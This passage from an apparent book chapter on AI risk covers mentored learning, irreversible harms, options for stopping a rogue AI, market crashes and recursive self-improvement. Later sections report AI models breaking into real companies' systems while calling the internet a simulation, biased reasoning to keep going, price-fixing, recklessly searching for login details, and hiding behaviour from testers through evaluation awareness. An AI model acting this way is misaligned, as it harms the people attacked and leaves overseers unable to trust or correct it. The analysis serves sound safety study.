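### Asking a mentor

An agent doesn't have to learn everything by experience if it can ask someone who already knows. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, give their agent a mentor. In each round the agent either acts by itself or asks the mentor, who shows it what they would do. The agent's score is its chance of avoiding catastrophe in every round, calculated by multiplying its chances in each round, as in the survival formula.

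When a harm can't be undone, the target for a learning agent is much stricter than usual. Learning theorists normally require only that an agent's average error per round shrink towards zero. But an agent that runs a 0.1 per cent risk of catastrophe in each of 10,000 rounds has a tiny average error and almost no chance of surviving. Plaut, Zhu and Russell therefore require the agent's total risk beyond the mentor's to shrink towards zero.

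They first prove that this is impossible in general. Even if the mentor can avoid catastrophe with certainty, in some situations any agent either asks constantly or is almost sure to cause a catastrophe. They then show that it becomes possible if the mentor's decision rule belongs to a known family of rules that an agent could learn in a world without catastrophes. As the number of rounds grows, the agent becomes almost as safe as the mentor, and the share of rounds in which it asks falls towards zero.

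The 2025 paper extends this to an agent that must also do its job well. This matters because an agent that only has to avoid catastrophe may do so by achieving nothing. The paper compares the agent's total reward with what the mentor would have earned from the same starting point, so if the agent falls into a trap the mentor would have avoided, the lost reward counts against it in every later round. According to the paper, its proof may be the first to show that an agent can earn high rewards while becoming self-sufficient in an unknown and dangerous environment that nobody resets.

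In their method, the agent picks a candidate action, then checks whether it has seen the mentor do the same thing in a similar situation. If so, it usually goes ahead, and otherwise it asks.

The mentor must answer whenever the agent asks, before the agent acts. The mentor need not be perfect, but the agent only learns to do about as well as the mentor, so it will copy the mentor's blind spots. The mentor's choice in one situation must also be nearly as good in similar situations, and the agent must measure similarity perfectly. For instance, a live database and a disused test copy may have almost identical names. An agent that judged similarity by name and had watched the mentor delete the test copy would confidently delete the live database.

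The amount of help required can also be enormous. The guarantee allows the number of questions over T rounds to grow roughly as

T^((2n + 1)/(2n + 2))

where n is the number of measurements needed to describe a situation. Ignoring the constants in the formula, a million rounds would mean about 100,000 questions if two measurements were enough, but about 530,000 if it took ten. Plaut and colleagues say plainly that the algorithm is not ready for practical use. They suggest that giving the agent a set of past examples to begin with could cut the number of questions a lot.

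Cohen and colleagues designed a mentored agent called Mentee, which asks its mentor for help more often when it expects to learn more. In the long run it does at least as well as its mentor and asks less and less. They point out that some very dangerous series of actions are so long and unfamiliar that a person may never carry them out, yet the same person may fail to recognise the danger when someone else proposes them. A mentor who demonstrates can therefore be safer than one who approves or rejects proposals. Most companies have people approve or reject proposals, like the manager who approves the medicine company's deletions.

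These results are encouraging for surgery or driving, where experienced people know most of the traps. They help much less with a system that does things no person has ever done, since nobody could act as its mentor. If Yudkowsky is right that the most serious problems first appear above a dangerous level of capability, the agent would have to ask for help in situations where nobody could give it. A mentor could still restrict a system to familiar situations, but this would rule out whatever the system might have achieved outside them.

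### What blocks recovery

Outside mathematics, we aren't given a table of probabilities that shows recovery has zero chance. The obstacles to undoing a harm differ from one harm to another.

Death is the clearest case, because nothing brings a person back. A population can recover from terrible losses, though, and a civilisation might too. Sienicki and Sienicki say that recovery need not reproduce today's institutions or technologies, as long as people keep or can rebuild enough for a worthwhile future. They also distinguish extinction from the loss of fertility. If everyone became permanently infertile and no technology could help, extinction might become unavoidable decades before the last person died.

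Copying model weights destroys nothing, but undoing it would mean deleting every copy, and copies are easy to make, easy to hide and as good as the original. Suppose 1,000 people have downloaded a model that turns out to be dangerous, and each is 99 per cent likely to delete it when asked. If they decide independently, the chance that they all delete it is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 23,000, and one remaining copy is enough to make a thousand more. This is why Casper and Mindermann treat the spread of risk after a release as irreversible.

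Publishing a model's weights is irreversible even if the model never hurts anyone. A developer that keeps the weights private can publish them later, but once it has published them, it can't retrieve the copies that other people have made. It can still reduce any harm by warning people or helping to fix the weaknesses that the model exploits. A company that offers a model only through its own servers can withdraw it in an afternoon, provided that nobody has stolen the weights.

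The spread of a running system to machines nobody can find is even harder to undo. An AI agent could go on copying itself and might try to avoid discovery, whereas a file on a disk does nothing until somebody uses it. People may not know at first what they are dealing with. RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes an exercise in which participants played senior US officials advising the president after a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents. To decide how to respond to other countries, they especially needed to work out who or what was responsible.

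Destroyed records and tools differ from all of these because people can often prevent the loss from being permanent by doing something quite dull beforehand. The medicine company's agent deletes the same live database in each of these cases:

- The agent has no permission to touch the backups. The company restores the records the same day.
- The agent can delete the backups, but the storage provider keeps deleted files for 72 hours. The company recovers if somebody notices in time.
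- The agent can delete the backups and the provider erases files at once, but there is a copy on a disk in a locked cupboard. The company loses whatever has changed since somebody last updated the disk.
- There is no other copy, so the records are gone. The staff can rebuild some of them from hospitals' invoices, but not all.

The mistake is the same each time, but the loss is permanent if no copy exists beyond the agent's permissions.

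Stix and colleagues recommend working through every action a new tool or connection would allow, and the bad consequences of each, before giving a system access to it. They add that a highly advanced system might manipulate poorly informed users into granting it more tools or connections. A backup is therefore less separate than it appears if the agent could reach it by persuading a single administrator.

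The worst cases combine several of these obstacles. A disaster might kill the engineers who understand the power grid, destroy their manuals and leave an AI running on machines nobody can locate. Recovering from all three would be far harder than recovering from any one of them, because people would need each of the missing things to restore the others.

### Fighting a system that has already spread

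People might still have drastic ways to stop a rogue system that is running in many countries. Vermeer (2025), in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, examined three for RAND. He imagined an AI that had spread or was about to spread around the world, threatened human welfare and the survival of the US government, and could operate without people to maintain it. He considered only options the United States might carry out alone, at short notice and with worldwide effect.

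The most violent option is to set off nuclear weapons in space so that their electromagnetic pulses damage electronics on the ground. Vermeer estimates that it might take about 150 detonations to produce strong enough pulses over even a tenth of the Earth's land. Buildings would shield much of the equipment inside them, perhaps even in the large computing centres that would be the main targets. Nobody could know how well the attack would work without trying it, so it would itself be a critical try.

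It could also leave people much worse off. The pulses would cripple the electricity and communications people needed to keep fighting, and the AI might survive on shielded machines or restore itself from backups. Unless America had persuaded other nuclear powers of its intentions, they would see what looked like a first strike and might retaliate. Vermeer thinks it extremely unlikely that all the conditions for success would hold.

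Shutting down the internet would be less destructive but still very harmful, because hospitals, banks, transport and public safety depend on it. An unprepared shutdown would do massive economic harm. It might also fail, because the internet's designers built it to survive the loss of many parts. Vermeer cites counts of more than 1,500 active sites where networks exchange traffic and more than 600 active or planned undersea cables, in addition to satellites and private networks. He thinks it would be impossible to physically disconnect all of it quickly enough to help. Partial disruption might slow the AI, but a capable system could find other routes. At best, a shutdown would contain the AI, and people would still have to find and remove every copy without using the internet to organise the search.

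His remaining option is to build more limited AI tools that would compete with the rogue system for computing power or find and delete it. This would cause less collateral damage if it worked. But nobody has built such tools for this purpose, nobody knows whether they could beat a sophisticated opponent, and the tools might themselves escape control.

Vermeer concludes that existing tools are unlikely to work reliably against a rogue AI that has spread worldwide, that countries need to plan together before a crisis, and that prevention matters most. He calls the analysis preliminary, and it relies more on judgement than measurement. He leaves out local measures, such as cutting the power to a data centre, though he says they would probably be essential to any broader plan.

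So his findings suggest that the options for stopping an escaped AI get much worse as it spreads, not that people would be helpless against every AI that escaped. Somebody can switch off the electricity while the system runs in one known building, but once it runs in thousands of unknown places, the remaining options might do as much damage as the AI. Nobody knows how widely a system would have to spread before that happened, or whether any present system could spread that far.

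### How to show that a harm is recoverable

The best evidence that people can recover from a disaster is that they have done it using only what the disaster would leave behind. To test whether it could survive a total deletion, the medicine company can give its staff an empty machine and the disk from the cupboard, block their access to the live system, and measure how long they take to send a correct order to a hospital. Companies often discover in such drills that a backup is incomplete or that the only copy of its password is in the live database.

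The drill has to test whether people can carry out the recovery, as well as whether the backup disk works. Sienicki and Sienicki note that the same institutions and infrastructure may support both preventing a catastrophe and recovering from it. If one administrator guards both the live records and the backups, anything that fools or removes that administrator defeats both protections. A recovery plan also needs people who are still free to carry it out and still know how. The housing office lost those people when its caseworkers retired.

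A successful drill proves that recovery is possible, but recovery may still be possible if a drill fails. For most large harms, people will have to judge from partial evidence. Engineers can test whether a region's power stations restart without outside electricity, but they can't rehearse the loss of a civilisation. As in Moldovan and Abbeel's example of the two routes, an official who says that society would surely find some way to recover has not yet identified one that people could follow.

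Governments could practise removing a rogue AI by running a contest on a closed network. The organisers would hide a known number of copies of a harmless program that spreads and tries to avoid detection, and a team would have to remove every copy before the network reopened. A team that removed 99 copies out of 100 would fail, because the last one could replace the rest.

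## Whether harm can outrun the response

Removing every copy of a spreading program is much easier if the response team starts when there are ten copies than when there are ten thousand. The number of copies it faces depends on how fast the failure unfolds, which might take seconds or weeks. The team's preparation depends on a different speed, how fast AI advances relative to safeguards, which people measure in months and years. Either speed can be high while the other is low. For example, a very fast failure can occur in technology that hasn't changed for a decade.

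### Two bad days on the stock market

Financial markets have the best records of fast failures, because computers do much of the trading and exchanges log every order. The CFTC and SEC's *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), a report by the US regulators of futures and shares, reconstructs the "flash crash" almost second by second.

At 2.32 that afternoon, a mutual fund began selling 75,000 futures contracts tied to the S&P 500 share index, worth about 4.1 billion dollars. Its program sold in proportion to how much everyone had traded in the previous minute, regardless of price. High-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell in fractions of a second, bought many of the contracts and soon began reselling them, often to each other. This trading made the fund's program sell faster. In one 14-second period, the high-frequency traders traded more than 27,000 contracts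 but bought only about 200 more than they sold. Other buyers had almost disappeared, and the price fell 1.7 per cent in about 15 seconds.

The Chicago Mercantile Exchange's computers then stopped all trading in the contract for five seconds. Terrence Duffy, the exchange's executive chairman, explained the rule to a Senate subcommittee (*Testimony of Terrence A. Duffy*, 2010). If a chain of automatic sell orders threatens to move the price by more than a set amount, about 0.5 per cent in this case, the system pauses trading. Traders can enter or cancel most kinds of order during the pause, but nobody can buy or sell. When trading resumed, the price steadied, and within three minutes it had regained more than 40 of the roughly 88 points it had lost within the hour.

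Nobody had to notice the fall or decide how to respond, because engineers had made that decision in advance. Duffy was defending his own exchange, and one episode can't prove that the price would have kept falling without the pause. But the regulators also found that the pressure to sell eased during those five seconds. By comparison, trading in individual shares had no such pause across all exchanges, and some shares kept falling. More than two minutes after the futures had begun to recover, shares in the consulting firm Accenture traded for one cent. Most prices were back to normal by about three o'clock, and the exchanges agreed to cancel more than 20,000 of the strangest trades.

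Knight Capital, a large trading firm, had no automatic stop when its software failed on 1 August 2012. The SEC's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013) describes how a technician installed new code on seven of eight servers and missed the last one. That server still had code for a function Knight had stopped using years before, and the new orders activated it. The function was supposed to stop trading once a customer's order was filled, but a change in 2005 had disabled the part that tracked how much had been filled. As a result, 212 small customer orders turned into 4 million trades in about 45 minutes, and Knight lost more than 460 million dollars. The loss pushed the firm to the edge of bankruptcy, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital’s massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013). Knight merged with a rival in 2013.

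Knight had longer than forty-five minutes to respond. Its computers began sending staff emails about the fault at 8.01, an hour and a half before the market opened. Nobody acted on any of the 97 emails, because Knight had not designed them as alerts. After the market opened, senior staff saw a huge position building up in an account with a 2-million-dollar limit, but exceeding the limit didn't stop the orders. The engineers looked for the cause while the system was still trading. In one attempted repair, they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, which made those servers fail in the same way.

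Knight could probably have avoided most of its loss by disconnecting the system first and investigating afterwards. The SEC criticised it for having no clear guidance on when to disconnect a system. The harm grew faster than Knight could respond, partly because computers trade quickly and partly because the people who could have stopped the trading had neither useful warnings nor a plan.

### Time for a second opinion

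Acting immediately can also be a mistake. On the night of 26 September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system reported that the United States had launched a nuclear missile, and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, had to tell his superiors whether the attack was real. American missiles would have taken about half an hour to arrive.

Petrov reported the alarm as false because he thought a real first strike would involve far more than five missiles, he knew the system was new, and ground radar showed nothing. He wasn't certain, and a different officer might have decided differently. Investigators later concluded that the satellites had registered sunlight reflected off clouds as missile launches.

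The delay helped because it gave Petrov access to other evidence. He would have learned very little from studying the same satellite warning for half an hour. A system that launched missiles as soon as the satellites reported an attack would have removed both the delay and the chance to check the radar.

The two cases also differed in how much harm a hasty mistake would have done. An unnecessary pause at the Chicago exchange would have delayed traders by five seconds, while a mistaken nuclear launch would have killed millions of people. It therefore makes sense to automate a pause that is reversible and does little harm, even if it is sometimes triggered by mistake, but to leave enough time for human judgement about irreversible actions.

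### How much an hour matters

Computer intrusions happen at speeds between these extremes. The *2025 Global Threat Report* from CrowdStrike, a security company, found that after breaking into one machine, criminal intruders in 2024 took an average of 48 minutes to reach another on the same network. The fastest took 51 seconds. Another security company, Mandiant, reported in *M-Trends 2025* that half of the attacks it investigated in 2024 had gone undetected for 11 days or more. We can't subtract one figure from the other, because they come from different sets of victims and some intruders stay quiet on purpose. But they suggest that many organisations would notice an intruder only long after it had spread. The delays were similar or longer in 2026, when OpenAI took nine days and Anthropic about three months to find out that their models had broken into other companies.

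Suppose a program starts on one machine and the number of machines it controls doubles every hour. After t hours it controls

2ᵗ machines

so it has 1,024 after ten hours, about 262,000 after 18 and just over a million after 20. At the halfway point in time, it has reached only a thousandth of its final size. Someone who finds it at hour 10 might consider it a minor problem, and someone who finds it at hour 18 has 256 times as many machines to clean.

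Suppose a response team can clean 600 machines at the start of each hour, before the rest double. If it begins at hour 10, it faces 1,024 machines and leaves 424, which become 848. It cleans 600 of those, the remaining 248 become 496, and it finishes in the third round. If it begins at hour 11, it faces 2,048 machines and leaves 1,448, which become 2,896, and it falls further behind every hour. The same team fails if it starts an hour later because it can only catch up when it starts with fewer than 1,200 machines.

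A program that spreads by copying itself can't keep doubling forever, because it runs out of machines with the right weakness. Once it controls half of them, half of the vulnerable machines it reaches are ones it already has. Its own traffic can also clog the network, and owners disconnect machines or repair the weakness. An AI agent that needs to copy its model is limited further, because a large model runs well only on expensive chips, most of which are in data centres. However, an agent may not need to copy its model to every machine it controls. For example, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face while their models ran on OpenAI's computers.

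These limits don't necessarily take effect in time to help. In January 2003, the number of machines infected by a worm called Slammer at first doubled about every 8.5 seconds. *Inside the Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) found that its growth slowed once it had used up much of the available network capacity. By then it had nearly finished spreading, and within ten minutes it had infected more than 90 per cent of the vulnerable machines on the internet. Only about 75,000 machines were vulnerable, so most computers were never in danger. But the owners of vulnerable machines had no realistic chance of responding after the attack began, and the machines that escaped were the ones that people had already patched or that had never had the flaw.

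### How quickly AI is improving

How long people have to prepare for more capable attackers depends on the pace of AI progress. One common measure of that pace is METR's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that a model completes half the time. The Decoder reports that it grew from about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5, a model from 2022, to roughly twelve hours for the best models in early 2026. That is about ten and a half doublings in roughly four years, or one every four to five months on average.

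The measure has several limits. A model that fails half the time is not reliable enough for most jobs. METR's tests are mainly software tasks that a computer can score, and people's work is often messier. In May 2026, METR said its current tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. One of its researchers, Ajeya Cotra, thinks a horizon of 100 hours by the end of 2026 is plausible, but METR would need longer tasks to confirm it. Other tests also have little room left to measure improvement. On SWE-Bench, in which models fix faults in real software, scores rose from about 2 per cent in late 2023 to 93.9 per cent.

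AI companies also use their models to help develop new ones, which might speed up progress further. People call this recursive self-improvement, but METR (2026) notes that some writers use the term for any feedback from a model's abilities to the next model, while others reserve it for growth that AI sustains by itself. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) reports that people still choose the research goals, check the results and oversee the computing infrastructure, so recursive self-improvement is already happening only under the broader definition.

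That might change soon. In *Automating AI Research* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark estimates at least a 60 per cent chance that by the end of 2028 an AI system will be able to build its own successor with no human involved. He describes this as a view he holds reluctantly after looking at public information. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* warns that full recursive self-improvement might increase the risk of people losing control, because how developers secure, monitor and shape their systems would matter much more. A flaw in one model could affect how it builds the next.

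### When feedback feeds itself

Automating research doesn't guarantee that progress will keep getting faster. The mathematician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that a machine more intelligent than any person could design better machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, explain why it might not. Discoveries usually become harder to make as researchers use up the easy ones, so progress keeps getting faster only if AI speeds up research enough to compensate.

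They ask whether progress would keep accelerating if companies added no more researchers or computing power. Their simplest version of the model includes algorithms, the methods that developers use to train AI. Better algorithms produce a given level of ability from less computing. They can also affect later research in two ways: researchers can build on them directly, and they produce more capable AI, which helps with the research. Progress sustains its own acceleration if

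a + (b × c) > 1

where

- a is the percentage change in the pace of discovery when algorithms improve by 1 per cent, leaving out any help from better AI
- b is the percentage rise in AI capability when algorithms improve by 1 per cent
- c is the percentage rise in the pace of discovery when AI capability rises by 1 per cent.

Suppose a is 0.3, b is 0.5 and c is 0.8. The total is 0.3 + (0.5 × 0.8) = 0.7. When algorithms get 1 per cent better, researchers make discoveries only 0.7 per cent faster, so algorithms keep improving but by a smaller percentage each year. If AI becomes a much better researcher and c rises to 1.6, the total is 1.1. A 1 per cent improvement then makes discoveries 1.1 per cent faster, so algorithms improve by a larger percentage each year.

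Cunningham and colleagues tried to estimate how close AI research is to self-sustaining acceleration. They measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many tests into one score. They calculated that acceleration would sustain itself if each extra point on the index made AI research at least 15 per cent more productive. They roughly estimate that each point has made it 9 per cent more productive since companies launched coding agents, and this figure seems to have been rising.

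This is useful mainly for showing what an explosion would require. The estimate comes from reports of how much AI speeds up engineers, which may not match how much it speeds up research as a whole. METR, where two of the economists work, calls the calibration very loose and a first draft, and says it can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. The figures therefore don't support a claim that an explosion has begun or that one is far away.

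The pace of progress doesn't settle the matter either. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) uses a number like the one epidemiologists use for the spread of a disease. Small improvements grow from one generation of AI to the next if the number is above 1 and fade if it is below 1. The number can pass 1 before anyone sees progress speed up. Progress can also be very fast while the number is below 1, for example because companies are buying many more chips. So four years of rapid growth in time horizons doesn't by itself show that AI is driving its own improvement.

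### What might slow it down

Sceptics emphasise that research needs more than intelligence. Suppose a team takes ten days to test an idea, with six spent writing the code and four running an experiment on a fixed set of chips. If AI writes the code ten times faster, the whole cycle takes 4.6 days, so research goes a little more than twice as fast. Even if AI wrote the code instantly, the cycle would still take four days, because better programming wouldn't shorten the experiment.

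Cunningham and colleagues list several possible bottlenecks besides computing for experiments. Researchers might run short of good data, computing for training new models, or chips to run the AI that does the research. AI might be good at most research tasks but lack the judgement to choose worthwhile projects, in which case the number of skilled people would limit the pace of research. Or AI might improve quickly at making AI research more efficient, for example by shortening training runs, without becoming equally good at other tasks, such as running or attacking a company.

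A METR experiment gives the sceptics some support. It used a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible, in which people had made training 33 times faster through 82 improvements. METR gave six AI models the improved version and a budget of up to 10,000 dollars. According to The Decoder, they made only small contributions. But people had already found most of the easy gains, and METR estimated that even experienced contributors needed about 16 hours of work for each further 1 per cent. The result shows that the models were weak at further improving a heavily optimised program. It is less informative about research where people have left more to find.

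Bottlenecks can also loosen. AI might choose better experiments and so need fewer of them. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* adds that higher economic output can pay for more research, which in this case could include buying more chips. This would take longer than improving software, since it requires building factories and power stations. A bottleneck that held for even three years would give people a lot of time to prepare.

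In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave a much shorter timetable. He warned, according to Veiga, that swarming agents could take over the internet within six to twelve months if companies don't put more time into safeguards. At the average pace since 2022, time horizons would double between one and three times in that period. Nobody knows whether that would be enough, because time horizons don't measure the ability to take over a network. "Take over the internet" could also mean anything from disrupting a lot of traffic to controlling most of the machines. The July attack was serious, but it reached 41 of Hugging Face's servers, which is very far from controlling the internet.

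Amodei knows more than most people about what unreleased models can do, and outsiders can't check some of his reasons for taking the risk seriously. His warning is therefore a good reason to look for evidence urgently, but it can't replace that evidence.

### A shrinking margin can still be enough

Sienicki and Sienicki express the comparison between AI and its safeguards as a gap:

gap = AI capability − capacity for control

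If capability grows faster than people's capacity to control it, the gap widens. This alone doesn't make the safeguards inadequate, because they may have started out much stronger than necessary. Safeguards may also be inadequate already, even if the gap stays the same. Nobody has a common unit for the two quantities, so we can't use this comparison to determine which situation we are in.

Suppose a hospital can shut out an intruder six hours after a break-in, and attackers using the best AI available to them need 72 hours to reach the hospital's backups. Each year, better AI halves the attackers' time, while the hospital's response time stays the same. The attackers need 36 hours after one year, 18 after two and 9 after three, so the hospital still shuts them out in time. After four years they need four and a half hours, and they reach the backups first. A second hospital that takes 80 hours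 to respond would have been too slow even before the AI improved.

If the first hospital cut its response time by a third each year, it would stay ahead for eight years instead of three, even though attackers were still improving faster. To find out whether faster AI is dangerous for a particular organisation, we need to know how long attacks and responses take, as well as how those times are changing.

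Some safeguards also weaken less than others as AI improves. A monitor that reads an agent's plans and looks for lies will probably do worse against an agent that lies better. If the agent has no physical connection to a backup, its hacking skill matters much less, though it might still persuade someone to connect the two.

### Defence at the same speed

People can also automate their defences. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used AI models to extract experts' arguments about AI risk from a popular podcast. The AI researcher Yann LeCun argued on the podcast that everyone will have an AI assistant at least as smart as any AI that tries to manipulate them, and that the assistant will block these attempts the way a spam filter blocks spam. He added that people have always developed countermeasures to new technology, and that AI breakthroughs spread too quickly for anyone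 to keep a decisive lead.

The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy argued that permanently controlling superintelligent AI is impossible, and that people can recover from cybersecurity mistakes but would get no second chance after an existential failure. According to Koçak and colleagues, Yampolskiy and an opponent of his view agree on the present state of the technology, and both consider extinction unacceptable. They disagree about how fast new abilities will arrive and whether people could recover from failures, which are largely questions that evidence can help answer.

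The Chicago exchange's five-second pause supports LeCun, since an automatic defence worked where people would have been too slow. Defenders also have some advantages over attackers. They can search their own software for weaknesses before anyone else sees it, and they control the power and the cables. But they also face bottlenecks. An AI might write a repair for a hospital's software in a minute, but the hospital would still need to check that the repair didn't stop its ventilators from working.

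Automatic defences can also do harm. During the flash crash, many trading firms' computers automatically stopped trading when prices moved too far. Each pause protected the firm and gave its staff time to think. But so many firms stopped buying at once that some shares had almost no buyers left, which is how Accenture's price reached one cent. The New York Stock Exchange slowed trading in several falling shares, and Duffy believed that their prices kept falling because the orders went to other exchanges that had no such rule.

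False alarms are another problem. Suppose the medicine company installs a monitor that checks its agents once a minute and shuts them down if something looks wrong. If one check in 10,000 raises a false alarm, the company will have about one unnecessary shutdown a week. Before long, somebody will probably turn the monitor off or make it less sensitive. An attacker could also trigger the monitor deliberately to stop deliveries.

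A defence that strikes back is more dangerous. If two countries let AI systems retaliate against cyberattacks, one system might mistake a fault for an attack and disable part of the other country's network. The other system would then be responding to a real attack. The two systems could exchange several rounds of attacks before an official in either country had read the first alert, so no one would be in Petrov's position to judge it a false alarm.

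### Timing the response

Organisations can measure much of this by rehearsing. For example, a company could release a harmless self-spreading program on a closed network, without warning on a holiday weekend, and practise removing it. The company would record when the first alert appeared, when a person read it, when someone with authority decided to act and when the last copy stopped. At Knight, these separate times would have been much more useful than the total, because they would have shown that nobody read the emails. The slowest drills also matter more than the average, because a team that usually responds in an hour is still in danger if it takes three days on one weekend in ten.

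To compare these response times with the speed of an attack, researchers could let the strongest available AI attack the same sealed network and measure how long it takes to reach the backups or to spread to more machines than the team could clean. They could measure attack and response times again with each new generation of models, first with the old safeguards and then after the defenders had time to adapt. If an attack took nine hours in the spring and three in the autumn while the response still took four, AI capability would have outrun that organisation's defences, but not if the response had fallen to one hour.

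AI companies could supply the missing figures on the pace of research. Cunningham and colleagues ask them to publish how fast their algorithms are becoming more efficient, how they divide research spending between people, data and computing, and what share of technical advances comes from AI. Companies could also report how long they take to test and repair a new model's safeguards, and how that compares with the time until the next model. If repairs take five months and a new model comes out every four months, each model will be out of date before its safeguards are ready.

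## Whether small failures give enough warning

People who expect to correct AI as they go rely on repairs that come too late for one model still working on the next. They also hope for warning shots, which are survivable failures that reveal a danger before a worse failure occurs. A warning shot helps only if weaker systems already have the dangerous tendency, the repair still works on stronger systems, and people act on what they have seen.

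### Known faults, unexpected severity

After its July disclosure, Anthropic found a fourth break-in, from January 2026, and withdrew part of its first account. It had said that its models attacked real companies because they believed they were in a simulation. It now thinks it trusted the models' written reasoning too much, and that this reasoning was biased towards conclusions that let them continue the task. When researchers replayed the Mythos 5 incident with clearer signs that the targets were real, the model mostly carried on, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous.

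Anthropic had described milder forms of this behaviour before it discovered the break-ins. Claude Fable 5 had talked itself into price-fixing in a business test, despite having called the practice unethical. Claude Mythos Preview had taken reckless steps to search a computer for login details. But Anthropic's pre-release tests gave no warning of anything this severe. None of its hacking exercises had included both mixed signs of whether the internet was real and a task with no permitted solution.

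Anthropic then simulated that situation and counted the runs in which a model did something severely harmful, such as planting malicious software or breaking into another company's system. Claude Opus 4.6, 4.7 and 4.8 did so in 21, 22 and 39 per cent of runs, Mythos 5 in 82 per cent, and Mythos 5.1 in 33 per cent. A forecast based on the Opus trend would have badly underestimated the rate for Mythos 5, and extending the trend through Mythos 5 would have overestimated the rate for Mythos 5.1. The exact rates should be treated with caution because an automated tester was trying to provoke the models. Still, Anthropic knew what kind of fault to expect but not how bad it would be.

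### When a model recognises a test

Tests can also miss a tendency because the model recognises that it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness. Suppose the medicine company's agent hides mistakes in 10 per cent of real tasks, but recognises 80 per cent of tests and behaves perfectly in those. Testers will catch it in 10 × 0.2 = 2 per cent of tests. The next version hides mistakes in 20 per cent of real tasks, twice as often as before, but it recognises 95 per cent of tests, so testers catch it in only 20 × 0.05 = 1 per cent, half as often as before.

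In 2025, Apollo Research and OpenAI found that a model wrote increasingly often about being tested during one training run, although that stage of training was meant only to improve its abilities. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026), in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, report that newer runs show a similar rise in a broader habit they call metagaming, in which a model reasons about how somebody outside the scenario might grade or monitor it. One model that had to give a safety board a copy of its private answers wondered whether a hidden check would compare the copy with the original. Metagaming increased even in tests where the model's reasoning did not get longer, so the rise wasn't simply a result of more reasoning overall.

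In another of their tests, a model has the chance to falsify records. Both the falsification and the metagaming had almost disappeared by the time OpenAI released the model. Schoen and Nitishinskaya can't yet tell whether it learned to be honest or learned not to write down its thoughts about who was checking. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes an outside evaluator that declined to judge a leading model's alignment because the model mentioned being in a test too often for the results to be reliable.

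Recognising a test doesn't always improve a model's behaviour. In Anthropic's simulation, Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions only in runs where it called some part of the situation fake, so a test may make a model look worse than it would be in real use. But Mythos 5 had also called the real internet a simulation while it attacked real computers. Testers would need to know whether a model believes its situation is real, and how that belief affects its behaviour, before they could correct their results.

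Evaluation awareness would be easier to plan for if it grew predictably with model size. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) reported a power law across four families of models, which would mean that each doubling in size multiplied awareness by the same factor. Manek (2026), in *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models*, tested 11 models, covering more sizes per family, and found no simple law that fit them all. In some families, awareness didn't rise steadily with size. In two of them, the signal was easiest to read in the late layers of small models and the early layers of large ones.

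*Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (Singh and Chaudhary, 2026) found that smaller models tend to react to a prompt's format, while larger ones more often infer from context that they are being tested. All the models studied were fairly small, and leading ones may differ. Even so, a detector tuned on a small model might rely on the wrong clue, or examine the wrong part of the network, when used on a larger one.

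### Fixes that carry over

Some remedies work beyond the tests and models used to develop them. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) set AI agents to work on ten known faults, including deception, flattery and giving away private information. The agents, which ran on Claude Opus 4.8, proposed a way to retrain a small open model, trained it for about half an hour, saw its scores and tried again. For each fault, the agents' top method improved the result on a test they never saw. The methods chosen for further checks also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger.

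Anthropic reports that, on deception, the agents closed 85 per cent of the gap between the model's original score and a perfect one, while human researchers closed 20 per cent. The comparison favours the agents because they could try roughly 150 methods and keep the best, while the humans couldn't revise their ideas after seeing a result. More relevant here, the agents' improvements did not generalise when they worked against a single test, and each successful search had used three to five different tests. So a developer who retrains a model until it passes the one test it failed may have fixed very little.

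Chen and colleagues also had Claude Sonnet 5 correct an early version of Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. After about 60 hours, the corrected model scored 65 per cent on an audit of all ten faults, close to the 72 per cent scored by the version Anthropic released. This is encouraging for people who hope each generation of AI can help align the next, but the two models were only two points apart on the Epoch Capabilities Index.

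The study covers only faults that researchers had already named and could score. Chen and colleagues didn't check whether the improvements survive long training on other tasks, and OpenAI traced part of the cause of the Hugging Face attack to such training. The 4.7-fold increase in model size was also small compared with the increase from GPT-2 to GPT-3, which was more than a hundredfold. None of the models could have overpowered humanity, so the study can't show whether a remedy would still work on a system that could. Yudkowsky worries most about that change.

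He and Soares think AI developers are badly placed to learn from any failure. In *Will there be warning shots?*, part of their book's online supplement, they describe the fire that killed the three Apollo 1 astronauts in 1967. NASA's engineers understood every component, traced the fire to a probable cause near some damaged wiring, and redesigned the spacecraft. AI developers retrain a misbehaving model until the behaviour becomes rare, without finding out what caused it.

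Anthropic's investigation partly supports them. The company could not find a root cause for Mythos 5's biased reasoning, but found that more alignment training reduced it on a held-out test. A fix can work even if nobody fully understands why, but there is then less reason to expect it to work on a very different model.

Researchers who have become more hopeful tend to accept this limit. Transformer reports that David Dalrymple, a programme director at a British government research agency, cut his estimate of the chance that AI will cause human extinction from 40–50 per cent to 5–8 per cent. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research says that basic methods of using AI to help people oversee stronger AI have worked better than he expected, but he expects many things to break once models far exceed human ability.

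### What people did in 2026

Smaller failures came before the attack on Hugging Face, as people who hope to correct mistakes would predict, but OpenAI's staff let the tests continue.

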